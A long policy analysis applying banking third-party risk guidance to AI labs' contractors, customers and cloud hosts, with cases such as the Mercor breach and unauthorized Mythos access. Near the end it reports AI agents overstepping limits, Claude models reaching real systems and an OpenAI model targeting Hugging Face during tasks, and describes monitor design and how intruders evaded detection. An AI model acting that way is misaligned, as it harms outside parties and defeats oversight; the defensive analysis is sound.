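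Checking individuals is still worthwhile for the more serious roles. A lab could base the check on the person's access, with an identity check for someone who writes chemistry questions and a full background check for a security tester with a login to internal systems. It would also have to confirm periodically that the person it approved is the one doing the work, because remote workers can share or rent out their accounts. If a contracting firm won't let the lab identify its workers, the lab could still use the firm for tasks that involve no restricted model.

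### Selected customers

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Project Glasswing gave companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Mythos so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. They were chosen because they could put the model to good use, which is sensible for a programme meant to fix flaws in widely used software. But a company with very important software can still be careless about who uses its accounts.

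David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, and that a leak was bound to happen. His figure is an outsider's guess, but the risk does rise with the number of users. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each user independently has a one in 10,000 chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is about 0.6% with 60 users and about 26% with 3,000. Vetting each company more carefully might lower the risk per user, but limiting the number of users in each company would probably reduce the overall risk more.

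In February 2026, OpenAI opened a broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals can verify their identity to use its models for security work, and companies can request access for whole teams. Verification makes it easier to trace and ban someone who misuses a model, and it discourages people who want to stay anonymous. But it reveals little about a person's intentions or the security of their laptop. When a lab approves a whole team, it leaves most of the vetting to the employer, so it should find out how the employer vets its staff.

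Of the factors in the banking guidance, ownership may be the most useful for a lab to check when vetting customers. The agencies suggest that a bank identify the people or companies that ultimately own a third party. A lab that did this might discover that a small software company asking for early access belongs to a competitor, which could use the model's answers to train its own model.

### What a lab can do about a host it cannot inspect

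Due diligence is least satisfactory for cloud hosts. A large host typically gives its customers standard audit reports instead of letting each one inspect its data centres. A lab that spends billions of dollars may be allowed to inspect more closely, but it cannot monitor every machine continuously.

Banks have the same difficulty. The American Fintech Council (2026), a trade group, publicised a report warning that banks have limited contractual leverage over large cloud providers and AI developers, and limited visibility into them. In September 2026, regulators also said that core providers, the companies that run banks' main record-keeping systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

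Since the lab cannot find out everything about its host, it has to rely more on added controls. The lab aims to make the weights unreadable even to the people who run the machines.

The most basic control is encryption, which scrambles the model's weights so that nobody can read them without a key. It protects the weights on disk and in transit between data centres, so a stolen disk is useless to a thief without the key. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model. While the model is answering queries, an unencrypted copy is in the machine's memory, and someone who controls the machine may be able to read it.

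Encryption also depends on keeping the key secure. If the host keeps the key, a sufficiently senior administrator may be able to use it. A lab can instead keep the key in its own secure hardware, release it to approved machines and log each release. It can then stop any new machine from loading the model by withholding the key. But the weights are still exposed on machines that already have them in memory, and withdrawing the key does not affect copies already made from those machines.

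Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. A specially designed processor encrypts the memory that a protected program uses, with keys that stay inside the chip, so the host's administrators and operating software can read only scrambled data. The chip can produce a signed record of which software it is running. A lab can set its key server to check that record and withhold the key that decrypts the weights if the host has changed the software. The AI chips that do most of the calculation need similar protection, as do the connections between them.

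This is much stronger than ordinary encryption, but it still has several weaknesses. A flaw in the lab's own software could leak the weights from the protected area. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Researchers have also broken some of these protections by attaching equipment to a computer's memory, which is easier for someone who works in the building. The lab also has to trust the chip's designer. Amazon and Google design some of the AI chips they rent out, so a lab that uses those chips relies partly on its host's own hardware for proof that the host cannot read the weights.

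### The dispute over insiders at Anthropic's cloud hosts

In late 2025, a public argument began over how much protection Anthropic had promised against the companies that host its models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety and security commitments, Anthropic had promised that models under its ASL-3 security standard would be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this had to include espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

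Habryka inferred that the weights of Claude, Anthropic's main model, were in a large number of ordinary data centres, because customers could use it in many regions. He argued that if a senior executive at a hosting company ordered a theft, the company's team could alter access logs or redirect traffic to another machine, and then copy the weights from a machine's memory. He noted that Anthropic had published a paper on confidential computing, and said that most of the measures in it were not yet standard practice in data centres. Habryka relied on public information and did not know what protections Anthropic had arranged with its hosts.

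Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope because a May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

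The two replies are compatible, because a host's data centre can fully meet the standard if it doesn't cover people at the host who have that kind of access. Clinton's assurance alone therefore does not establish whether those people could copy the weights.

Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider meaning covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's employees would outnumber the outsiders, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to the systems, a much larger category. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves and was not sure why the policy used the broader wording. He guessed that people who could log in to the same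 machines but were not authorized to access the weights would find it quite difficult to copy them.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. A promise of protection against corporate espionage is misleading if it excludes the companies that own the computers without saying so, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision. Whether the risk was large is less clear. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three hosts would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, and said Anthropic's choice was not that reckless. Karnofsky doubted that the hosts had teams that stole from business partners or that executives would approve such a theft. A critic on Twitter pointed out that it would almost certainly be a felony and could permanently damage Microsoft.

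Karnofsky also said that his main worry with models of that capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that a rogue host added little to the danger. He accepted that this could change with more capable models. By April 2026 Anthropic had Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release, so the argument had already weakened.

According to a summary that Habryka posted, the same policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria in a partner's environment and to review its suppliers' security regularly. A bank following the 2023 guidance would also record what it could not verify about the host. A lab's record would include which of the host's employees could reach the machines, which of them the lab's controls could stop, and who at the lab had accepted the remaining risk.

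## Contracts, subcontractors and ending access

A lab can use a contract to cover part of what it could not check during due diligence. If a host's employee copies a file, the contract can require the host to report it, open its records and pay for some of the damage, though it cannot physically prevent the copying. The contract can also set out when the lab may cut off access, which is much harder to negotiate during a leak.

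### What the 2023 guidance suggests

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC leave each bank to decide whether a relationship needs a written contract and how detailed it should be. They list seventeen topics, including fees, insurance and customer complaints, that a bank typically considers depending on the risk. They want the board of directors to know about contracts for higher-risk activities. They also suggest that banks review signed contracts periodically, since a new risk may be a reason to renegotiate.

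A lab would care most about the terms on use and confidentiality. The agencies suggest that the bank and the third party specify what the third party will do, how it may use the bank's information, systems and buildings, and whether it may resell the bank's data or give others access to it. They say effective contracts typically prohibit the third party and its subcontractors from using or disclosing the bank's information except to do the agreed work or comply with the law.

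Other terms help the bank monitor the third party. Contracts generally provide for periodic independent audits of the third party and its relevant subcontractors, and a bank may reserve the right to conduct its own. The third party also agrees when and how it will report a security breach, and that the report will estimate the effects on the bank and list the steps it will take in response. The contract can also commit both sides to practice responding to a break-in together.

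A bank may ask the third party for notice before it brings in another company, rule out particular companies, or forbid it to hand over any of the work without the bank's consent. If a subcontractor does an essential part of the job, the bank may also want to see the subcontractor's audit results. The terms on default and termination set out what counts as a breach, how long the third party has to fix it, who pays for the transition, and how the bank gets its data back or has the third party destroy it.

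The agencies also warn against performance measures that reward speed or volume without regard for accuracy or compliance. A lab that pays a data contractor per finished task and sets tight deadlines gives workers a reason to share their accounts with friends who can help them keep up.

### When the other side has more power

Large suppliers often offer a standard contract and see little reason to change it for one customer. The 2023 guidance advises a bank in this position to work out what the contract leaves unprotected, whether it still meets the bank's needs, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the bank may use another supplier or do the work itself. Banks may also negotiate as a group.

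In practice, banks often cannot get even audit rights from dominant cloud and AI companies. The Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups addressed this in *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written after a roundtable of banks, suppliers (including Anthropic) and current and former regulators. They asked supervisors not to criticise a bank for failing to obtain information that is not commercially available.

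Banks at the roundtable also said that the detail in the 2023 guidance gives them leverage with suppliers. When a supplier refuses to hand over information about its finances or security, the bank can cite the guidance as its authority for asking. Some participants feared losing this leverage if the agencies cut the detail.

Four months later, the agencies proposed to do that, as Morrison Foerster notes. A bank could still ask for every clause on the old list, but a supplier's lawyer could reply that the regulators no longer mention those clauses.

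Neither text gives a lab the backing of a bank examiner, so its leverage depends on the other party. It can largely dictate terms to a data contractor that earns half its income from the lab. It can also impose almost anything on a small evaluator, including a veto over what the evaluator publishes, which would defeat much of the purpose of hiring an evaluator. A lab is in a weaker position with a cloud host, because moving a large training operation takes a long time. Its best chance to win better terms is before it signs or when it is about to place a much bigger order.

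Labs could use the old list as a starting point even after the agencies withdraw it. If several labs agreed on a standard set of clauses, in a way that complied with antitrust law, contractors would have one set of security terms to follow instead of five.

### Clauses for a contractor and a host

The clauses in this table translate the banking terms into a lab's situation. They do not come from any lab's actual contracts.

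| Term in the 2023 guidance | Clause for a contractor | Clause for a cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Named users only, each with their own login, for one project and one model version | Storing and running the model for the lab, with no use of the weights or queries for the host's own models |
| Confidentiality | No onward sharing, even with colleagues on other projects | No copies outside the agreed data centres |
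| Audit | The lab may test the contractor's security and read its access logs | Independent audit reports, plus logs of who has entered or administered the machines that hold the weights |
| Incident notice | Within hours of suspecting a breach | The same, including suspected attempts by the host's own staff |
| Subcontracting | The lab's consent before anyone else gets a login or a document | A current list of outside firms that can reach the machines |
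| Termination | Immediate suspension, then proof of deletion | Time to move the service, then proof of deletion that covers backups |

Named users are the easiest of these requirements to write into a contract, but also the most likely to lapse in practice. If a contractor's staff turns over every few weeks and the lab takes ten days to approve a replacement, the new worker will probably borrow somebody's password. The lab has to approve people quickly for the clause to work. If it does, it will have a list of users that lets it cut off one person without stopping everyone else's work.

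The important choice in an incident notice clause is when the notice period starts. If it starts when the contractor confirms a breach, an attacker can use stolen logins for two weeks while the contractor investigates. If it starts at the first reasonable suspicion, the lab will receive some false alarms. The lab should accept them without complaint, because a contractor that expects to lose its biggest customer over a false alarm will wait until it is certain.

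Proving deletion is harder, because nobody can show that no copy exists. A signed certificate helps by giving the lab someone to sue, but encryption helps more. If the lab encrypted the files and holds the only key, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups the host has forgotten about. It doesn't affect copies made while the files were decrypted. For documents, the lab can often avoid the problem by letting contractors read them on its own systems, which leaves little to delete.

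The agencies also advise banks to check whether any cap on a third party's liability is proportionate to the bank's potential loss. No proportionate cap is realistic for a leaked model. Suppose a contractor earns $3 million a year from a lab and accepts liability for up to twice that. The $6 million might pay for the investigation and the lawyers, but it would be tiny compared with the damage a thief could do with a dangerous model. A lab with limited bargaining power should therefore concede financial terms before it gives up fast notice or the right to suspend access.

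### How far down the chain to look

A third party usually has its own suppliers, and they have suppliers too. In the 2021 draft, the agencies used the term "critical subcontractor". Some commenters thought the agencies expected a bank to oversee every subcontractor, although the bank has no contract with them and little influence over them. The agencies dropped the term from the final text, which focuses on how a bank evaluates the third party's process for choosing and overseeing subcontractors.

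The agencies still suggest that the bank consider where subcontractors are and whether the third party relies on a single subcontractor for several activities. They also suggest including subcontractors in the bank's inventory where the risk justifies this.

The Consumer Bankers Association report argues for a firmer limit on a bank's responsibility. A bank would be responsible for checking how its direct suppliers manage subcontractors and for making sure that its standards pass down the chain, but not for supervising anyone with whom it has no contract. The report notes that a bank may face legal obstacles even in asking to see a contract between its supplier and a subcontractor. The report comes from trade groups with an obvious interest in less work for banks, but it is right that a bank can't enforce a contract it hasn't signed.

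The limit doesn't fully apply to a lab when a subcontractor's employee will have a login to a restricted model. The lab can refuse to create the login until it knows who the person is, even if it has no contract with the subcontractor. It has far less control over companies further down the supply chain, as the attack on one of the AI industry's main data suppliers showed.

### The Mercor breach

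Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In early April 2026, Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it had suffered a security breach linked to LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that many companies use to connect their software to AI services.

The attackers reached Mercor indirectly, through a software package called LiteLLM. A group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of it on 24 March on PyPI, the official store of packages for the programming language Python, according to the blog post *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*. Companies often install new versions of such packages automatically. Any company that installed the malicious versions ran the attackers' code on its own machines, where the code searched for passwords and access keys. An attacker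 can use these to log in like an employee.

The malicious code entered LiteLLM through another piece of software that LiteLLM depended on, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database. The entry reports damage to more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that companies use to build and test programs. A lab that hired Mercor was thus exposed to a weakness at least three steps away, in software its own staff may never have heard of.

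It is less certain what the attackers took. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. Lapsus$, an extortion group, then offered to sell about four terabytes of what it said was Mercor's data. According to the blog post, the thieves claimed to have 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of stored files, including video interviews, passport scans and Social Security numbers.

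The worst possibility for the labs was that the attackers had also taken training data and information about secret projects, though Fortune treated reports of this as unconfirmed. Some of Anthropic's information probably did get out, since the group that reached Mythos in April reportedly used material from Mercor to guess where the model was. The security company Halborn (2026) warns that someone who knows how a lab collects its training data could also find it easier to slip harmful examples into it.

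After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI said it was continuing its Mercor projects while it checked whether any of its training data had leaked, according to *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*, a summary of press reports by the aggregator Particle.news. The summary also reports that Mercor had moved to contain the incident and brought in outside investigators.

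Meta's pause kept new data away from Mercor while its systems might still have been open to attackers. The pause could not recover anything the attackers had already taken, and some people who worked on Meta's projects through Mercor could no longer log their hours. OpenAI's decision is defensible if Mercor had fixed the vulnerability, but a lab can rarely be sure of that in the first week. As a middle option, a contract could let the contractor's workers continue on the lab's own systems while the lab cuts every connection to the contractor's systems.

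### Would better oversight of subcontractors have helped?

A lab that had kept a list of Mercor's critical subcontractors would probably have listed Mercor's cloud provider and perhaps a payroll company, but would be unlikely to have listed a free library that connects one program to another. The agencies define subcontractors broadly enough to include any supplier a third party enlists, but a clause that requires notice of new subcontractors will not normally require anyone to report a software update. A modern company may depend on thousands of software packages, and no lab could approve them all.

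The agencies' decision to drop the term was therefore fairly sound in this case. Their alternative was to examine how the third party manages its own suppliers, which would have helped only if the lab had asked about software as well as companies. The 2023 guidance doesn't mention software under subcontractors, but its points for due diligence include the third party's inventory of its technology and the security of its source code.

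The lab could have asked specific questions, such as whether the contractor installs a fixed version of each package or the newest one, and whether it waits a few days before adopting a new release so that others have time to find malicious code. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a sensible contractor would make exceptions for urgent ones. The lab could also have asked whether the machines that download packages hold keys to customers' data, and how long the contractor would need to replace all its keys.

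Even good answers would only have lowered the odds. A lab can limit the damage more reliably by leaving less data with the contractor. The banking guidance provides for data to be returned or destroyed mainly when a relationship ends, but a lab could require a contractor to delete each batch of work 30 days after delivery. Even in a long relationship, a thief could then take only about a month of finished work instead of several years' worth.

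A lab that insists on checking each worker's identity encourages its contractors to collect passport scans like these. The Next Web reported that the breach led to a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The lab could instead ask for a record that someone checked the passport, with the date and result, and require the contractor to delete the scan. This would leave less evidence if a worker's identity later came into question, but most workers will never come under suspicion, and a leaked scan could expose any of them to identity theft.

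### Handing over a service and cutting off access

Banks mostly worry about ending a third-party relationship too abruptly. If a bank drops its payment processor, its customers still expect to make payments the next day. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC therefore advise banks to consider alternative suppliers, the time and skills needed to move the work, the cost, and the effect on customers. They also mention access controls, connections between computer systems, and the data the third party still holds, but most of their advice concerns a smooth handover.

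A lab needs this kind of planning for its main cloud host. It can't leave suddenly without taking its own products offline, and during part of the move both the old and new hosts will have the weights. With most other outsiders, the lab needs the right to cut off access before discussing it. Two standard banking terms would get in the way. "Reasonable notice" gives a careless or hostile user time to collect more of the model's answers, and a chance to fix a breach is useful only if the breach can be fixed.

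A lab's contracts with outsiders could let it suspend access immediately on reasonable suspicion, but then require it, within a few days, to give its reasons and either restore access or end the contract. That requirement protects the outsider from a lab that suspends access for convenience and never decides whether to restore it. The agencies suggest that a bank consider whether a supplier should keep working during a dispute. A lab's contract with its host should require the host to keep the service running during a dispute, while its contract with a contractor or customer should let access stay off.

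Closing an account may not end a person's access, because they may still have a session open, and their company may have built an access key into its own software. If a customer reaches the model through a cloud host's platform, the host may also have to act, and its contract should commit it to doing so within minutes. Labs could borrow the banks' idea of joint rehearsals by cutting off a test user without warning and timing how long each route to the model stays open.

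Once an outside party has a copy of the weights, the lab can only demand deletion, sue, or ask the police to seize the machines. The lab should therefore treat any transfer as permanent when deciding whether to allow it, whatever end date the contract gives.

A lab cannot take back what a contractor has learned, but it can make some of that knowledge useless. After the contractor leaves, the lab can change passwords, move models to addresses that nobody could guess from earlier ones, and fix the weaknesses described in the contractor's reports. It usually can't make a training method useless, because it will want to keep using the method itself. Almost its only protection then is a duty of secrecy that outlasts the contract, and that duty does not bind a thief who took the method from the contractor's files.

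### The NSA loses Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all customers. A US government export control directive had required it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The customers who lost access included parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic intelligence agency. According to one of two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the analysts could still use the model in the week after Anthropic's announcement.

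Defense One attributes the loss of access to the export controls. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the NSA's red teams, which try to break into the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. These accounts do not conflict, because the second identifies the arrangement that gave the red teams access, and the export controls remain the most likely reason it stopped covering them.

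The directive was about foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone's access. One plausible reason is that it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. Glasswing alone had grown to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and an American company may employ many foreign engineers. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A list of named users would have to record nationality to support a selective cutoff, and collecting that information would raise privacy and discrimination problems.

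The 2023 guidance suggests that a bank be able to leave a contract without penalty if its main federal regulator formally directs it to. A lab needs the same protection when a government orders it to cut off customers, but it should not have to give the "reasonable notice" that the guidance includes, because such an order may take effect the same day. Customers should plan for losing the model halfway through a project.

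The second anonymous source said that the NSA, after losing access to one model, might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. A lab that wants to end a relationship completely therefore has to check every version and every agreement for remaining access.

The government later restored access to Mythos 5 for approved "trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained restricted for the time being. According to GovCon Wire, the Commerce Department did not specify how many organizations would get access or how it would choose them, so it is unclear whether the NSA's teams were included. Either way, those teams would have kept whatever they had already learned from Mythos about the weaknesses in their networks.

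## Monitoring access while it lasts

A lab can suspend an outsider's access only if somebody notices a reason to. Due diligence shows what a third party was like on the day of the check, but afterward people leave, suppliers change and workers find quicker ways to log in. Banks use the term "ongoing monitoring" for the checks they make during a relationship.

### What banks monitor

In their 2023 guidance, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC write that ongoing monitoring lets a bank confirm that a third party's controls still work and that the third party can still meet its contractual obligations. It also lets the bank escalate and respond to serious problems. A bank typically reads reports on the third party's performance and controls, meets with its representatives, and regularly tests the bank's own controls over the relationship. If the risk justifies it, the bank may also test the third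 party's controls.

The agencies list fourteen factors to consider at this stage. Most are changes in things the bank checked during due diligence, such as the third party's finances, insurance, key staff or subcontractors. Others, such as trends in customer complaints, become visible only once the work has begun.

Nearly all of these factors concern the third party as an organization, and none directly covers how its people use their access each day. The closest is the third party's ability to keep the bank's systems and information confidential, which a bank might judge from an annual audit report. An evaluator could do well on every factor even if one of its testers shared a password with a friend.

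The agencies advise more frequent or more thorough monitoring for higher-risk activities, including critical ones. They note that risks can change during a relationship, and a bank may then change how often it checks and what information it uses. Their examples of problems to escalate include security breaches, data loss, weakening finances and repeated audit findings. Managers report significant issues to the board of directors and track the fixes, including the third party's. The board considers whether the managers have done enough.

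A breach at one supplier can also be a reason to watch the others more closely. The Mercor breach became public in early April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. A lab in that position would have good reason to increase its monitoring of other contractors until it had worked out what the thieves could do with the stolen information.

Escalation to a board suits problems that develop slowly. Directors who meet every few months can deal with a supplier that is running out of money, but they can't do much about an unauthorized person who is already using a model. The agencies also say that staff who monitor third parties need enough authority. For a lab, that would have to mean having someone on duty at all hours who is allowed to cut off access before explaining why.

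Several commenters on the 2021 draft wanted the agencies to encourage "active, continuous, real-time monitoring" instead of periodic assessments. The agencies declined to encourage any specific approach and wrote that monitoring can be periodic or continuous, as long as it fits the risk. This is reasonable for much of what a bank monitors, such as a supplier's insurance policy, which changes once a year. But the agencies give no separate advice for things that can change within a minute, such as who is using a login.

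The 2026 proposal drops the list of monitoring factors, which would leave banks with even less detail. A lab that followed it would know that its riskier relationships need more oversight, but would have to work out what to monitor and how often.

### How long improper access lasts

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the frequency matters. Suppose an outsider starts using a model improperly at a random moment, and the lab reviews its access records every *T* days. The next review is *T*/2 days away on average. If each review has a probability *q* of finding the problem, the lab needs 1/*q* reviews on average. It therefore misses the problem 1/*q* − 1 times, and each miss adds another *T* days. The improper access lasts on average

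*T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) days.

| Time between reviews | Review never misses | Review finds half | Review finds one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 183 days | 548 days | 9.5 years |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 285 days |
| One week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 67 days |
| One day | Half a day | 1.5 days | 9.5 days |

A crude daily check ends improper access sooner on average than a flawless monthly review, even if it misses nine times out of ten. A daily check that succeeded only once in 183 attempts would be as slow on average as a flawless yearly review.

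A lab can estimate *q* by asking trusted employees to misuse test accounts without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches 12 of 20 attempts, *q* is about 0.6, although real intruders may hide better than the lab's staff.

The formula gives only the time until the lab finds the problem, and the lab then needs time to act. If a daily check never misses but the security team takes a week to close the account, the problem lasts 7.5 days on average instead of half a day. Even half a day is a long time with a very capable model, because someone who sends a query every 30 seconds can send 1,440 in twelve hours.

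The formula also holds only if each review has an independent chance of finding the intruder. A check that looks for dangerous questions will miss an intruder who never asks one, however often it runs. Suppose a daily check has a 50% chance each day of finding each of nine intruders, but a tenth looks entirely normal and keeps access until the lab's yearly removal of old accounts. The ten then keep access for nearly 20 days on average, and the tenth accounts for more than 90% of the total. Running the same check every hour would only reduce the average to about 18 days, so the lab would gain far more by adding a different kind of check.

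### The Mythos incident

The people who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 seem to have been inconspicuous intruders of this kind. Press accounts rely mainly on Bloomberg's reporting. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, writes that the group had used the model continuously since the day Anthropic announced it and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes the group as part of a community that looks for unreleased AI models. The group's members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that they could use Mythos at that moment, but weaker evidence of how long they had been using it and for what, because Bloomberg probably had to rely partly on the group's own account for those details.

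Anthropic first said that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, without confirming or denying the story. Jungco reported on 22 April that Anthropic had found no evidence of activity beyond the supplier's environment or of any effect on its internal systems, and was still investigating. That is reassuring to the extent that Anthropic had good records of activity in the supplier's environment.

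Other outlets repeated the story with small differences. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, which helped the group get in. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the worker got in and then opened the model to colleagues. Jungco's article first puts the access "just days after" the limited release, but later cites The Guardian as saying it happened the same day. These articles all draw on the same original reporting, so their agreement on the main points is little further evidence for them.

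It is also unclear which supplier's environment the group used. Jungco quotes the Financial Review as saying nobody had made clear which supplier was involved. Tom's Hardware overstates Mercor's role when it writes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor", since the group also relied on a contractor's access.

The limited release and Jungco's article both date from April, so the access had lasted at most about three weeks by 22 April. None of the three articles gives the date the access ended or the outcome of Anthropic's investigation.

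Anthropic's monitoring probably did not discover the group. The company said it was looking into a report, and the group still had access when Bloomberg wrote about it. It would be strange for Anthropic to have left that access open to learn more about the intruders, as security teams sometimes do, because it considered the model too dangerous to release. The incident seems to have become public because the group, unlike a spy or a criminal, was willing to show a journalist what it could do.

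David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that if a random online forum had reached Mythos, then "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence, and the forum's access does not prove that China also got in. But nobody can rule out a Chinese breach just because no other intruder has come forward.

At least three controls appear to have failed. Access granted for a contractor's work could also be used to reach a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected companies. Knowing the model's location helped the group get in, so the protection depended partly on keeping that location secret. The group then kept using the model, and no one stopped them. If Tom's Hardware is right that several people used one worker's access, Anthropic also had no effective way to tell them apart.

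The agencies advise banks to test their own controls regularly, and doing so might have helped more than any review of the contractor. On the day of the announcement, a tester at Anthropic could have logged in with a contractor's permissions and tried to reach Mythos.

Monitoring the group's queries would probably have achieved little. According to Tom's Hardware, its members gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. Millions of people ask AI models to build websites. It was suspicious that these particular people were using Mythos at all, and a lab can check who is using a model without reading their queries.

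### Identities, logs and expiry

A lab can make this check only if each person has a separate login. If twelve people share one account, the lab can't tell them apart or know whether a thirteenth has joined. A login is also easier to lend if it needs only a password. The lab can tie each login to a particular laptop or a physical security key, so that a worker who lends it has to hand over the device too. Each time someone tries to use a restricted model, the system would check whether that person is on the list for that version and refuse anyone who isn't.

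Monitoring individual users is harder with customers because their employees often reach the model through the customer's own software, which may use one key for everybody. The lab could require the software to give each employee a separate code and attach it to their queries. The customer would keep the list that links codes to names, and the lab could still see if one person suddenly sent 20 times as many queries as usual.

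The system also has to log how the model is used. A basic log shows who used which version, when, from which device and how heavily. A fuller one also includes the queries, the answers and any actions the model took. The lab should keep its logs where the outsiders it is monitoring can't alter them. If customers reach the model through a cloud host's platform, the lab also needs quick access to the host's records.

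Stored logs let a lab check past activity when it learns of a new danger. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, although the evidence was already in Anthropic's records.

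Companies worry that such records could expose their trade secrets, and evaluators object to the lab being able to read their tests. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic has introduced for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with keeping none of the customer's data. This protects customers' secrets well, but with any such arrangement there is only one chance to detect misuse, because nobody can go back to a conversation that the lab did not keep. For a model as dangerous as Mythos, a lab could reasonably insist on keeping full records for a few months, with strict limits on which of its employees may read them.

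A person or an automated system also has to read the logs, and the main difficulty is false alarms. In an invented example, 3,000 people have access and an automatic check wrongly flags 0.1% of them each day. That makes three false alarms a day, which one employee can investigate in an hour if each takes 20 minutes. At 1%, there are 30 false alarms and ten hours of work a day, and staff will soon start closing alerts without investigating them properly.

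A lab can reduce false alarms by choosing signals with few innocent explanations. One such signal is a contractor trying to open a model unrelated to the contract, particularly after several failed attempts. Heavy use at three in the morning is easier to explain, since a tester may simply have a deadline. The lab can also set up a decoy, such as an entry for a nonexistent model, and raise an alert whenever someone tries to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, though a curious employee will occasionally trigger the alert.

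Automatic expiry works even when every alert fails, because nobody has to notice anything odd or remember to close the account. If an evaluator has three weeks to test a model, the login can stop working on the last day unless a named person at the lab renews it. In the earlier example, one intruder in ten looked normal and kept access until a yearly clear-out. If every login expired after 30 days, that intruder would keep access for 15 days on average, and the average for all ten would fall from nearly 20 days to about three.

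Expiring access stops an intruder only if the intruder depends on the login that expires. It also fails if managers renew access out of habit, which is likely when a manager receives 200 requests at the end of every month. The lab could ask the manager to confirm something specific about each person, such as the project and the date it ends, and let the access lapse if no answer comes. Some people will lose access in the middle of their work and complain, but the lab can restore it within the hour.

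### Watching what the model does

When a model can act by itself, a lab needs records of what the model does as well as who is using it. Many models now work as agents, running programs and using websites to complete a task, and they may do things the user never asked for. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the tests behind the company's search, Claude models got into real computer systems through a misconfigured outside test environment. A lab that read only the testers' requests might have missed this.

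OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in August 2026. A month earlier, one of its models had targeted the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had not covered all tool use by models. That monitoring had focused on models in use inside the company and on the largest training runs, which OpenAI considered the riskiest.

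In the new system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They then pass only the small share of activity that looks suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine how the model used its tools, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

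OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. A bank's supplier normally keeps working while managers investigate a problem. That makes sense for payments but would be dangerous for an agent that might be breaking into someone's computers.

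If OpenAI meets both targets, up to about an hour passes between the first sign of serious trouble and the pause. That is much shorter than any interval in the banking guidance, but still slow for software, since an agent that acts every five seconds takes about 720 actions in an hour.

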